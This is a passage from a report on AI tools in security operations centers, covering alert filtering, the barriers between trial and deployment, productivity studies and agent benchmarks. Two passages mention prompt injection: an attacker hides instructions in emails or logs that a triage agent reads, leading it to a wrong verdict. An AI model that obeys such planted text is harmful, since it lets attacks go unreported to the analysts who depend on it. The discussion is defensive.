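Some errors then go unnoticed. An analyst who wastes ten minutes on a false flag knows the AI was wrong, but no one reports the error when the AI closes a real alert. In the example, this happens about 37 times a year. A closed alert does not always mean a missed attack, since an intrusion often sets off several alerts and one flag may be enough to expose it. But whatever made one alert look harmless may make the others look harmless too.

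A team that leaves 67% of its alerts unread, and chooses which ones to read at random, would miss an average of 6.7 of the 10 real ones every day, compared with the 37 a year that the AI would close. Analysts choose better than that, but a SOC with a large backlog could still miss fewer attacks by letting a decent classifier close alerts. The case for the AI is much weaker in a SOC that reads every alert.

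Unread alerts are easier for a SOC to notice than wrongly closed ones. Someone will ask about a backlog of 6,700, whereas 9,890 closed tickets look like finished work. Checking a sample doesn't solve this, because analysts who reviewed 200 randomly chosen closed alerts every day would find a wrongly closed one about once every 16 months. A SOC would learn more by planting fake attacks and counting how many the AI closes. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) uses synthetic attacks in a similar way to test the performance of whole SOCs.

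### What each method removes, and what it can get wrong

Filtering goes further than the other approaches because it removes alerts before an analyst sees them, and it has the strongest evidence from live settings. Besides the 2021 study, Ndichu and colleagues cite a later system by Ban and colleagues that cut false positives by 53% on company logs. DeepCASE clusters similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole cluster at once. It reduced their workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. All of these studies are peer-reviewed and involved analysts. Two of the survey's authors also wrote some of the filtering studies it covers, but other co-authors graded the evidence in those studies.

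None of this shows how a filter performs after two years. Networks change, so a model trained on last year's normal behavior gradually goes out of date. Filters usually learn from analysts' past decisions, including the mistakes. Attackers can also work out what a filter ignores and imitate it. Hand-written exceptions have a similar weakness. Each one probably made sense to the person who added it, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that measures to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

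Prioritizing keeps every alert but puts the most worrying ones at the top, so analysts don't have to decide what to read first. It can still miss attacks, as filtering can, because if a team has time for only 500 alerts, nobody will read a real one ranked 501st. Some products add up points for each user or computer and alert an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the impossible-travel sign-in from Singapore scores 40 points, the new forwarding rule scores 50 and the threshold is 80. The analyst then gets one alert instead of two, but only after the forwarding has begun.

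There is less evidence from live networks for prioritizing alerts. A 2020 study by Aminanto and colleagues reduced the false positive rate by 31% on a company's network alerts, and another system improved how a real SOC handled its queue, but much of the remaining work uses simulations. Vendors report large reductions from scoring systems, but there has been little peer-reviewed testing. Ndichu and colleagues add that organizations without an inventory of their devices are unlikely to benefit, because ranking alerts requires knowing what each computer is for. Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees said they lacked that information, so the poor visibility some SOCs complain about is also a reason AI would disappoint them.

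Grouping joins related alerts into a single incident so that analysts don't investigate the same thing repeatedly. The sign-in, the forwarding rule and any warning from the employee's laptop would become one case. But a bad grouping can hide an attack. If the software puts the sign-in with 30 harmless VPN alerts, an analyst may dismiss all 31 together. If it splits an attack into pieces, each piece may look harmless.

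Grouping scores impressively on benchmarks, but there is very little evidence from working SOCs. Of the 11 representative studies that Ndichu and colleagues list, nine rely on data from one program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Those data are suited to Linux computers, so cloud services, including the kind of email account in the Toronto and Singapore example, remain largely untested. Few of the studies report how much analyst time their methods saved.

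AI investigation takes over looking things up and drafting the report, which filtering and ranking leave to people. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a set of language-model agents that work together on triage. An agent can check whether the employee has traveled, while ordinary classifiers know too little about the circumstances of an alert. But an agent can also invent a fact, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or log entry, and may then write a polished report with the wrong verdict. Analysts need time to check such reports and may not be good at it. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, analysts often reached the right verdict with the wrong explanation.

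Ndichu and colleagues judge the evidence for language models less mature than the evidence for older methods, and say it does not yet support fully autonomous decisions on critical security work. None of the benchmarks they examined measures triage accuracy on real alerts. Their search closed in spring 2026, so it leaves out the newest agents. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a SOC still has to measure how many genuine alerts they wrongly close on its own network.

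### Does fatigue drive adoption or block it?

False alarms probably both create a need for automation and block its adoption, though the evidence that they block adoption is more direct. Only two of Alahmadi and colleagues' 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. Interviewees' explanations for why so few SOCs use them included the many false alarms the tools themselves raise, a lack of historical data to train on, and the absence of any body to accredit the models for government networks. One analyst in Kokulu and colleagues' study gave false positives as the reason not to trust automation fully.

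Distrust seems strongest where software would act on its own. Target's detection tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because false positives have eroded trust in the tools. Their study covered seven SOCs, too few to establish what most SOCs do, but the reasoning fits the arithmetic. If a classifier flags 110 accounts and only about 9% of the flags are correct, it is sensible to have an analyst review them all, but disabling them automatically would lock out about 100 innocent people.

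The argument that fatigue drives adoption is based more on workload calculations than on what buyers said. Seven of the nine managers who discussed automation with Kokulu and colleagues wanted more of it, compared with a third of the analysts. But managers associated automation with faster response, and few considered false positives a serious problem. None of these studies tested whether SOCs with many false positives adopted AI sooner than SOCs with few.

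Both effects could operate in the same SOC. Too many alerts give a team reason to try AI for sorting and investigation, while its experience of false positives makes it reluctant to let the AI close alerts or disable accounts. That would leave many teams using AI without depending on it, as the SANS surveys found, though the surveys had no question about whether false positives were the reason. The evidence of distrust also comes from interviews conducted in 2022 or earlier, when the tools in question mostly raised alerts. Analysts may feel differently about an agent that clears their queue, particularly if they rarely see the alerts it wrongly closed.

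## What keeps a successful trial from becoming part of daily work?

A trial can show that a model does a task well when someone gives it the right data. To use the model every day, a security operations center (SOC) has to supply that data itself, give the model access to live systems, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and find a way to notice them. Security staff who have worked with language models tend to blame these problems, more than the models, for how little work they have delegated to them. They may be misjudging the models, but several of the problems would remain even if the models were perfect.

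### Why report writing got through

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defenses by attacking them. Each person listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The lists yielded 15 distinct uses.

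Writing incident reports ranked high on both scales. At the time of the interview, one engineer's SOC was still testing a tool for this and was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the tool had gone into production. Most participants rejected the models for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. They thought these uses would matter a great deal but were not yet feasible.

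Much of the difference comes from the job itself. By the time anyone writes a report, analysts have collected the evidence and decided what happened, so the model needs little information beyond the ticket. The analyst who worked the case can catch mistakes by reading the draft. Analysts also find the task tedious and do it unevenly, so the model doesn't have to write very well to be useful. If it fails, someone writes the report by hand.

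Detection has none of these advantages. A red teamer objected that raising an alarm should not depend on chance, and a security chief pointed out that the SOC's millions of daily logs are far too many to feed to a language model. Also, when a model misses an attack, there is no output for anyone to check.

Opinion on triage was more mixed than the overall rejection suggests. Participants thought an assistant that compares new alerts with old ones would be feasible and valuable, but none had one, and most wanted it to advise analysts rather than replace them. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had gone further and deployed a language-model application that triages impossible-travel alerts like the one from Toronto and Singapore. These alerts are good candidates for automated triage because they have few innocent explanations and the SOC can look most of them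 up. The interview doesn't show how often the application is wrong.

These findings are the beliefs of practitioners who volunteered for a study about language models. Those interviewed in January 2025 were describing much weaker models than those interviewed in April 2026. Thurner and colleagues label each use or problem as either experienced or only imagined, but they count it as experienced if even one participant had experienced it. The paper's reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better supported than it is.

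### What a trial on selected data hides

The evidence for a single alert is often spread over several systems. To judge whether two sign-ins are suspicious, for example, a model needs the sign-in log, the VPN records, the laptop's EDR data and perhaps a travel booking. In a trial, somebody exports the relevant records and puts them in one place. Choosing those records is a large part of the investigation, so the model gets credit for work that a person did.

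In daily work, the model may get only some of the records. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) examines how banks use AI for threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). A bank's security officer said in the study that feeding a model partial data from too many sources produces noise. Another participant said the data exists but is spread across a range of old systems, and that nobody can expect meaningful results from running an algorithm on ten different log sources.

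The products that hold the data may not connect to each other either. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues about customers whose security products work badly together, are poorly configured or were never put into use. Participants raised this problem about tools built on language models, but not about chatbots they used by hand. An analyst who pastes logs into a chatbot transfers the data manually, which helps explain why informal use spreads so easily. The SANS AI Survey found such use at 39% of organizations. Many trials also rely on people to transfer the data, so they give little indication of what a permanent connection would cost.

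The same SANS survey suggests that connecting AI to existing systems has become easier. Bromiley reports that this integration was the top challenge in 2025, while the leading concerns in 2026 were transparency in AI decisions (40%), the efficacy of vendors' AI (38%) and hallucination (34%), in which a model confidently states something false. One possible explanation is that more teams now get AI inside products they already own, where it comes connected to that vendor's data, though not necessarily to other vendors' data. In the SANS SOC Survey, Crowley found that 38% of respondents use vendors' AI tools without customizing them, 31% customize existing tools and 20% build their own.

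An organization may also own a connected feature without using it. A consultant told Karaosman and colleagues that banks often pay for AI modules as part of a SIEM or SOAR package but leave many functions switched off or confined to a test environment.

Local knowledge is harder to buy. One SOC manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, and the model had no information showing that the company had scheduled them. The backups are another benign trigger, like the outdated Java.

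A trial may not reveal how often a tool mistakes a company's ordinary activity for an attack. Public test data and vendor demonstrations don't include the company's own backups. If the team tests the tool on its closed tickets, an analyst may already have written "scheduled backup, ignore" in the notes, which gives the tool the answer. The choice of cases can also mislead. One SOC tried a language-model application on more than 300 emails that had evaded its spam filter, and an analyst there was pleasantly surprised by the results. If all of those emails were phishing, the test could measure how many the application caught but not how many ordinary emails it would block.

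Nearly all of Thurner and colleagues' participants suggested fixing this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Only one had used it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning, or further training a model on a SOC's own data, but none had done it, saying they lacked the data and the expertise. Retrieval would solve the backup problem if the backup schedule were in a document the software could find, but many SOCs would have to write that document first.

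A model that doesn't explain its conclusions causes little trouble in a trial, because the evaluators already know the right answers and can score a verdict of "harmless" without knowing how the model reached it. An analyst handling a live alert doesn't know the answer and can either trust the verdict or repeat the investigation. Repeating it uses up the time the tool was meant to save. A security officer at a bank said that people stop paying attention to a model whose alerts they can't explain.

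Many participants in both studies wanted models to show their reasoning and sources. This helps only if the reasoning reliably indicates whether the answer is right. An engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study warned that a model can give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and an analyst said that its citations aren't always reliable. A trial could test the explanations by including some wrong verdicts on purpose and checking whether analysts who read the explanations catch more of them than analysts who don't.

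About half of the participants in the interview study blamed unreliable output on missing context. One engineer said the SOC could not give the model the correct data. Thurner and colleagues conclude that readiness matters more than model capability, but caution that security experts may misread why a language model failed. The backup case could support either view. A stronger model with access to a few weeks of logs might have checked whether the same transfer happens every night and found the answer that way. A SOC could separate the effects of missing context and model capability in a week by running old and new models on the same alerts, with and without the local documents.

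### Saving time without counting misses

Even a SOC that solves these problems needs evidence that the tool is good enough to depend on. The most important measure is recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches (99% for the classifier in the earlier example). In Bromiley's survey, only 25% of respondents tracked recall, while 37% tracked precision, the share of the AI's flags that are real (9% for the same classifier), and 45% measured time and cost savings.

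If a SOC measures only time saved, an AI that closes every alert without reading it would get the best score. An AI that flags a single obvious attack a year would have a precision of 100%, even if it missed every other attack. Recall is the only one of these measures that counts missed attacks, but it is also the hardest to measure because the SOC has to learn about attacks that the AI dismissed. This difficulty probably explains the 25% better than carelessness does.

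Only 17% formally tracked the false-positive rate, although 41% measured the reduction in false-positive alerts. These are different measures, and the number of false alarms can fall just because the AI flags less of everything, including real attacks.

When asked how they validate AI, 52% of respondents said they hold periodic reviews, and 41% said they run the AI in parallel with traditional systems. A parallel run is a natural step between a trial and daily use because the AI processes live data while the existing process still determines the response. Each disagreement gives an analyst something specific to check. However, the comparison doesn't reveal attacks that both systems miss, and the SOC pays for two processes until it ends.

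Even so, the share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, and about two-thirds said an AI tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. The increase may come from wider use rather than worse tools. Teams can report only the errors they notice, so a team that checks its AI carefully could look worse in this survey than one that never checks.

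### Who answers for an error?

A wrong verdict in a trial is only recorded as an error, but in daily use it could let ransomware through. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if that happened. The chief expected customers to want accountability and to have no interest in the technology. A SOC can't settle this by improving accuracy, because someone must answer for the error even if the model is wrong only once a year.

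The lack of approval that stalls a careful team's pilot can also let a careless team come to depend on the model. A SOC manager described how this could happen. People use a language model at home, start to trust it, bring it to work, and skip the review once because it is easier, then skip it again. Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the researchers showed them, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

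Policy and practice also differ on data protection. SOC logs can contain patient records, financial transactions and customers' secrets, and all but one of the 25 participants distrusted the companies that provide language models. Almost all said that a SOC could easily solve this by running a model on its own machines, yet 19 of them worked in SOCs that use commercial cloud models. One security chief reported that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. A strict ban can therefore fail to prevent data leaks while leaving the SOC without an approved tool.

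Approval is also harder to get for a live tool than for a trial. The team running a trial can ask once for a copy of last month's logs with the names removed. An agent that investigates the Singapore sign-in needs standing permission to read sign-ins, mailbox settings and perhaps travel records, and a different department may control each of these. Those departments have reason to be careful. A red teamer in the study found a badly configured copilot that revealed every employee's salary.

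When people are unsure what the law allows, the easiest decision is to refuse an AI tool. One European analyst believed that no regulations applied, while a European engineer called the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation. The analyst was wrong, because the EU's data protection law covers personal data in logs, but the engineer may have been exaggerating. Participants in the United States worried much less about the law.

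Banks also have to satisfy auditors. A security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that auditors will not accept a conclusion if the bank cannot explain how the system reached it. A team leader said that AI output has to be defensible in internal compliance reviews before anyone can base a response on it. Another participant complained that nobody tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how well it performs. An accurate model could fall short on all three points if the bank keeps no record of its versions, evaluations and decisions. Keeping that record is mostly paperwork, but pilots rarely require it.

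The finance study is useful for these explanations, but its percentages have almost no value. It draws on six interviews from early 2025 and a survey of 14 people, so each survey respondent accounts for about seven percentage points. Only eight of the 14 worked in finance, and the others included a security chief in education and an intern. The 71.4% who expect AI tools to become dominant within five years are ten people. The figures for concern about explaining AI to regulators, 33.3% and 58.3%, match four and seven people out of 12, so two respondents probably skipped that question.

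The study's abstract is also inconsistent with its results. In the abstract, 57.1% of respondents use AI infrequently, but in the results 57.1% use AI tools daily. The share who had encountered attacks on AI systems is 28.6% in one and 35.7% in the other. Karaosman and colleagues acknowledge that the sample does not support general estimates. Their literature review may be more informative. It found that only 12 of 330 publications were relevant to AI in financial threat intelligence, and only one of those 12 reported a pilot or an operational deployment.

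Skilled staff are scarce. Bank officers said it is very hard to find people who understand both security and machine learning, which leaves them dependent on vendors. In the SANS SOC Survey, lack of skilled staff was the most common top challenge, though only 14% of respondents chose it. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants said only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the models help junior staff most. If both are right, junior staff gain the most from the models but are the least able to check them, so a SOC needs to keep its senior analysts involved.

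Managers may be more likely than their staff to believe that a formal process for AI is in place. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal program for managing AI risk. Only 57 leaders responded, so 50% is about 28 people, and a gap of 14 points is near the limit of what chance could produce, though Bromiley argues that it must be real because both groups answered the same question. The survey also didn't pair leaders with their own staff. Some leaders who reported a formal program also said they were still in the early stages of writing policy, so they may have used "formal" loosely. If the gap is real, an analyst who wants approval for a successful pilot may find no formal process for getting it, even though their manager believes one exists.

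### Costs that come before the gains

Most of the remedies so far take staff time before they save any. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a similar pattern across whole economies. To benefit from a general-purpose technology such as computers or AI, firms also have to invest in things such as new processes and training, which national accounts measure poorly. Early on, workers spend time creating assets that are missing from the statistics, so productivity growth looks worse than it is. Once firms start benefiting from those assets, measured growth is too high instead, so the curve dips and then climbs in a J shape. After counting the hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software, the paper puts US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official figure.

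Suppose a SOC's ten analysts spend all of their combined 1,600 hours a month on alerts, and the SOC adopts an AI investigation tool. For the first six months, connecting data, writing down local knowledge, testing and training take 320 hours a month. After that, checking and upkeep take 80 hours a month. The tool saves no time at first, then 160 hours a month, and later 320.

| Months | Hours spent per month | Hours saved per month | Change in time for alerts | Total hours gained or lost so far |
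|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 320 | 0 | −20% | −960 |
| 4–6 | 320 | 160 | −10% | −1,440 |
| 7–12 | 80 | 320 | +15% | 0 |
| 13–18 | 80 | 320 | +15% | +1,440 |

A manager who reviews the project after six months sees a loss of 1,440 hours, or nine months of one analyst's time, and might well cancel it. The count of closed alerts leaves out what those hours produced, which includes the data connections, the notes about backups and the trained staff. The trial did not show the dip either. If the vendor's engineers connected the data and the test cases needed no local knowledge, the trial would have shown 320 hours saved a month with almost no staff time spent.

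This argument can also be used to excuse any failing project. A tool that will never save more than 80 hours a month looks the same for the first three months as one whose savings will grow, but it never earns back what the SOC spent. A manager can guard against this by writing down in advance how many hours a month the tool should save by month six. In the example, 160 hours would be on track and 80 would be a reason to stop.

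Some evidence suggests that individual companies follow a J-curve. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds one in the net profit margins of firms outside the technology sector, which were lower in the early stages of adoption, but finds no clear J-curve among technology firms. Firms that expected to gain the most may also have adopted AI most aggressively, so adoption may not have caused all of the later improvement. Manufacturers are a closer parallel to the SOC. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) summarizes research in which they ran into short-term bottlenecks because new AI tools did not fit their existing practices. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software development is now at the bottom of its own J-curve, having adopted AI tools before the methods for verifying and governing their output.

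Nobody has measured how long the dip lasts in a SOC. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for estimating what companies stand to gain from AI, assumes that companies bear the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and that value arrives over 24 to 42 months. If SOCs followed that schedule, surveys from 2026 would be too early to judge projects that began in 2025. By the time the value arrives, the model a SOC chose in 2025 will be long out of date. The data connections and written local knowledge should still be useful with its replacement, which is a reason to spend on them even while models change quickly.

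### Is security slower than other fields?

Crowley writes that SIEM, EDR and SOAR each went from disruption to integration, and that AI has entered SOCs faster than any of them. The survey report gives no adoption curves for the older tools, so this is Crowley's judgment, based on long experience with SOCs. The report does show that endpoint security alerts now trigger a response in 86% of respondents' SOCs, and automated SIEM alerts in 78%. SOAR seems less integrated, since security leaders still rank a lack of automation and orchestration among their biggest barriers.

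EDR gets the highest satisfaction rating of any tool in the survey, while SIEM is the skill SOCs most want in new hires, with nearly twice the demand for EDR. An EDR product comes with a good deal of built-in information about how malware behaves on a computer, while a SIEM depends on the SOC to supply its logs and rules. An AI agent that investigates alerts has needs closer to a SIEM's, which suggests it will need years of tuning, although a capable agent might do some of the tuning itself.

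Crowley argues that teams that plan their data before buying tools are happier with those tools. The most capable SOCs gave their technology an average grade of 2.76, against 2.14 for the least capable. The report attributes the higher grade to collecting all data in the SIEM, but elsewhere attributes it to skilled staff. Only about 150 people answered that part of the survey, and SOCs with good data probably tend to have good staff too, so the grades can't show whether to fix data or staffing first.

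The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is the best source for comparison with other fields. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, uses it to examine where firms apply AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the survey's results by company size, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks them for health care, where mistakes can also do serious harm. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, used a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

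| Group | Share using AI | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US businesses | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| All US businesses | 24.6% | September to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US health care and social assistance | 27.6% | September to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
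| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Published in early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

None of these groups reaches the 78% or 79% of SANS respondents who use AI for security. The SANS samples lean toward people interested in the subject, and most American businesses are too small to have a SOC, so the fairest comparison is with the very large firms. Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey asks about firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), puts adoption at about 18% of firms but finds that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. Even so, these figures give no evidence that security teams were slow to start.

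Shallow use of AI is common outside security too. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and workers sometimes use it when their firm hasn't formally adopted it, much like the analysts who paste logs into chatbots. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. By comparison, the share of security teams that had made AI a regular part of their work, roughly one-third, doesn't seem low. Health care's rate of AI use is slightly above average, which also suggests that high stakes alone don't keep organizations from using AI, although a clinic that uses it only for billing counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

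Security differs from other fields because its opponents can exploit both delay and haste. A hospital that waits a year to automate its billing loses some money, but a SOC that waits also faces attackers who use AI to attack more quickly. A SOC that moves too fast gives attackers a new target, the model itself. Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants raised attacks on models without being asked, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A SOC's model reads text written by attackers every day. A trial on last month's alerts may make the model look safer than it is, because attackers wrote the text in those alerts before there was a model to fool.

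## How much does AI help defenders in controlled tests?

In randomized trials, security staff with an AI assistant usually finished their work about 20% to 60% faster, with equal or somewhat better accuracy. The best agent designs of 2026 missed about 3% of attacks when tested without a human. But companies that sell the tools ran or supported most of the human trials, and there is much less evidence that the gains carry over to live work.

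### Trials with human analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft's economists tested an early version of Security Copilot on 147 security professionals. A randomly chosen half got Copilot, and the other half used the same Microsoft security software without it. Everyone investigated two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one with a hijacked mailbox, by answering multiple-choice questions and writing a summary.

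Professionals with the copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, against 9.07 without it, and took 23% less time after an adjustment for the difference in accuracy. They saved the most time on the summary (46%), where they could paste in the copilot's text. A language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained, but it had no instructions to look for invented claims. On questions about how to respond to the attack, the copilot made professionals 26% slower and no more accurate. The economists attribute the slowdown to the copilot's loading time, which was often more than 20 seconds on a very short task.

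The same trial with 149 novices produced a much larger gain in accuracy. Novices with the copilot scored 9.67, higher than professionals without it. The copilot may make up for years of experience on these tasks, or the questions may have left out most of what experienced analysts do better. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what the copilot could do, and that real work would match less well. They showed that the copilot helps people answer a question they are given, but had less evidence that it helps them decide which questions to investigate.

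Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, describe a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. According to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), summaries that the language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, while analysts who worked with the model could produce more readable and consistent summaries with less effort. Counting the key facts in each summary would reveal the omissions but would miss the factual errors.

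The largest time savings come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a trial of an investigation agent from the vendor Dropzone AI. The alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated cloud alerts, either with the agent or by hand with Amazon and Microsoft tools. People using the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Dropzone supported the project, though the alliance says the company had no influence over the content.

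The accuracy results are less clear. The alliance's press release reports improvements of 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are improvements of only 13% and 5%. The larger figures may measure something else, since Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions". If Virtualization Review's scores are the share of people who reached the right conclusion, and the groups were about equal in size, the gap on the second alert is three people.

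*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) also tested Microsoft's copilot on IT administrators, whose work overlaps only partly with a SOC's.

| Trial | Participants | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy | Who ran or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 security professionals | 23% less | 7% higher | Microsoft |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | 26% less | 35% higher | Microsoft |
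| Bono and Xu | IT administrators | 30% less | 35% higher | Microsoft |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people in SOC and incident response roles | 45% and 61% less | 5–13% or 22–29% higher, depending on the measure | Cloud Security Alliance, with support from Dropzone |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 analysts | Less effort when analysts worked with the model | Frequent omissions or errors when the model worked alone | Google |

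### A sixfold gain from reading fewer emails

A later Microsoft trial tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The 167 outside analysts in the trial each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, another got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved, and a control group got them in random order.

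The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took about 51 minutes to review their 25 emails, and the control group took about 57, a difference that chance could easily explain. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they fit its other timings only as minutes for the whole queue.) Bono calculated the 6.5-fold gain by assuming that analysts would skip every email the agent called harmless, because Microsoft's product closes those emails itself. If 12 of every 100 reported emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes, an analyst reads 12 emails instead of 100. By Bono's estimate, this filtering accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%.

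The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the test set, but its precision and recall were around 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples. The calculated time savings are still large at that accuracy, with a gain of 5.0, or 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious. But an agent with 80% recall also closes one in five malicious emails without anyone reading them. In that scenario the agent and analysts together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference isn't statistically significant, so Bono concludes that the time savings don't reduce protection, but a trial this small could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

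In each queue, Bono also planted one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono argues that a SOC might as well let the agent close emails it judges harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. The result also suggests that an analyst's review may be a weak safeguard against malicious emails the agent misses. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, however, analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely than the control group to make the same mistake.

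### Customers who chose to buy

A randomized trial assigns the tool at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. Microsoft could not do this in its studies of customers, because the customers decided whether to adopt Copilot.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that had adopted a generative AI tool with 88 similar ones that had not. Adopters resolved incidents 30% faster, but only in the third month. The p-value was 0.0487, so a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large slightly less than 5% of the time. Across three separate months, the chance of at least one such result by luck is closer to 14%. A delayed effect is also plausible, since staff need time to learn a new tool.

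Even a solid statistical result would not show that Copilot caused the improvement. Suppose 100 SOCs each take 10 hours to resolve an incident, and a tool that does nothing goes on sale. Half of the SOCs are hiring analysts, which will cut their time to 7 hours. Because they have money to spend, 40 of those 50 buy the tool, compared with 10 of the other 50. Three months later the buyers average 7.6 hours and the non-buyers 9.4. The buyers' average has fallen by 24% and is 19% lower than the non-buyers', but the tool caused none of the difference. Matching SOCs by their starting times wouldn't help, because they all started at 10 hours. Selection bias can also hide a real gain, for example if SOCs tend to buy a tool when their workload is getting worse.

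Bono, Grana and Xu say they cannot rule out such differences. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up covering 378 adopters, reports that adopters reopened 68% fewer security incidents. Without filtering the data, the reduction was 19% and no longer statistically significant. An estimate that depends this heavily on filtering is a poor basis for a budget, even if there are good reasons to filter. Fewer reopened incidents could also mean that analysts investigated better the first time, or that they rechecked less.

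Microsoft's marketing lacks this caution. *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites live-operations studies and randomized trials as evidence of "immediate, integrated value", although the 2024 customer study found no faster resolution until month three. It also announces that Microsoft 365 E5, a business subscription, now includes Security Copilot, so many organizations will have the tool without having chosen it. If Microsoft switched it on for them in a random order, the company could run an experiment that was not possible in its customer studies.

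### Agents tested on their own

Benchmarks of AI agents don't have this problem, because every agent gets the same alerts. But they vary greatly in how much of the investigation is already done for the agent. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a test in which an agent got all six invented alerts right, while simple rules missed one attack. An older benchmark, SIABench, gives the agent an alert and the relevant recording of network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder one, ALERT-BENCH, which gives the agent only the alert and access to a working SIEM, so the agent has to decide what to search for.

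In one test, five common agent designs, all using the same language model, assessed 1,247 alerts from a four-day simulated attack. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The agents often took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, though they might have searched in the wrong place. When searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

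Tsegai and colleagues then split the job among several agents. One proposes a verdict, and another challenges it without having seen the first one's reasoning. A third decides, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same arrangement. On this test, organizing the investigation better greatly improved the results without any change to the model.

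The test was narrow, however. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, whereas the new design missed seven and raised about a dozen false alarms. The agents did not have this shortcut, so the comparison between designs is still informative, but the test hardly measures whether an agent can tell a malicious web error from a harmless one. Almost all the attack alerts also came from automated website scanning, which many SOCs would treat as background noise, and only two involved an intruder gaining higher privileges.

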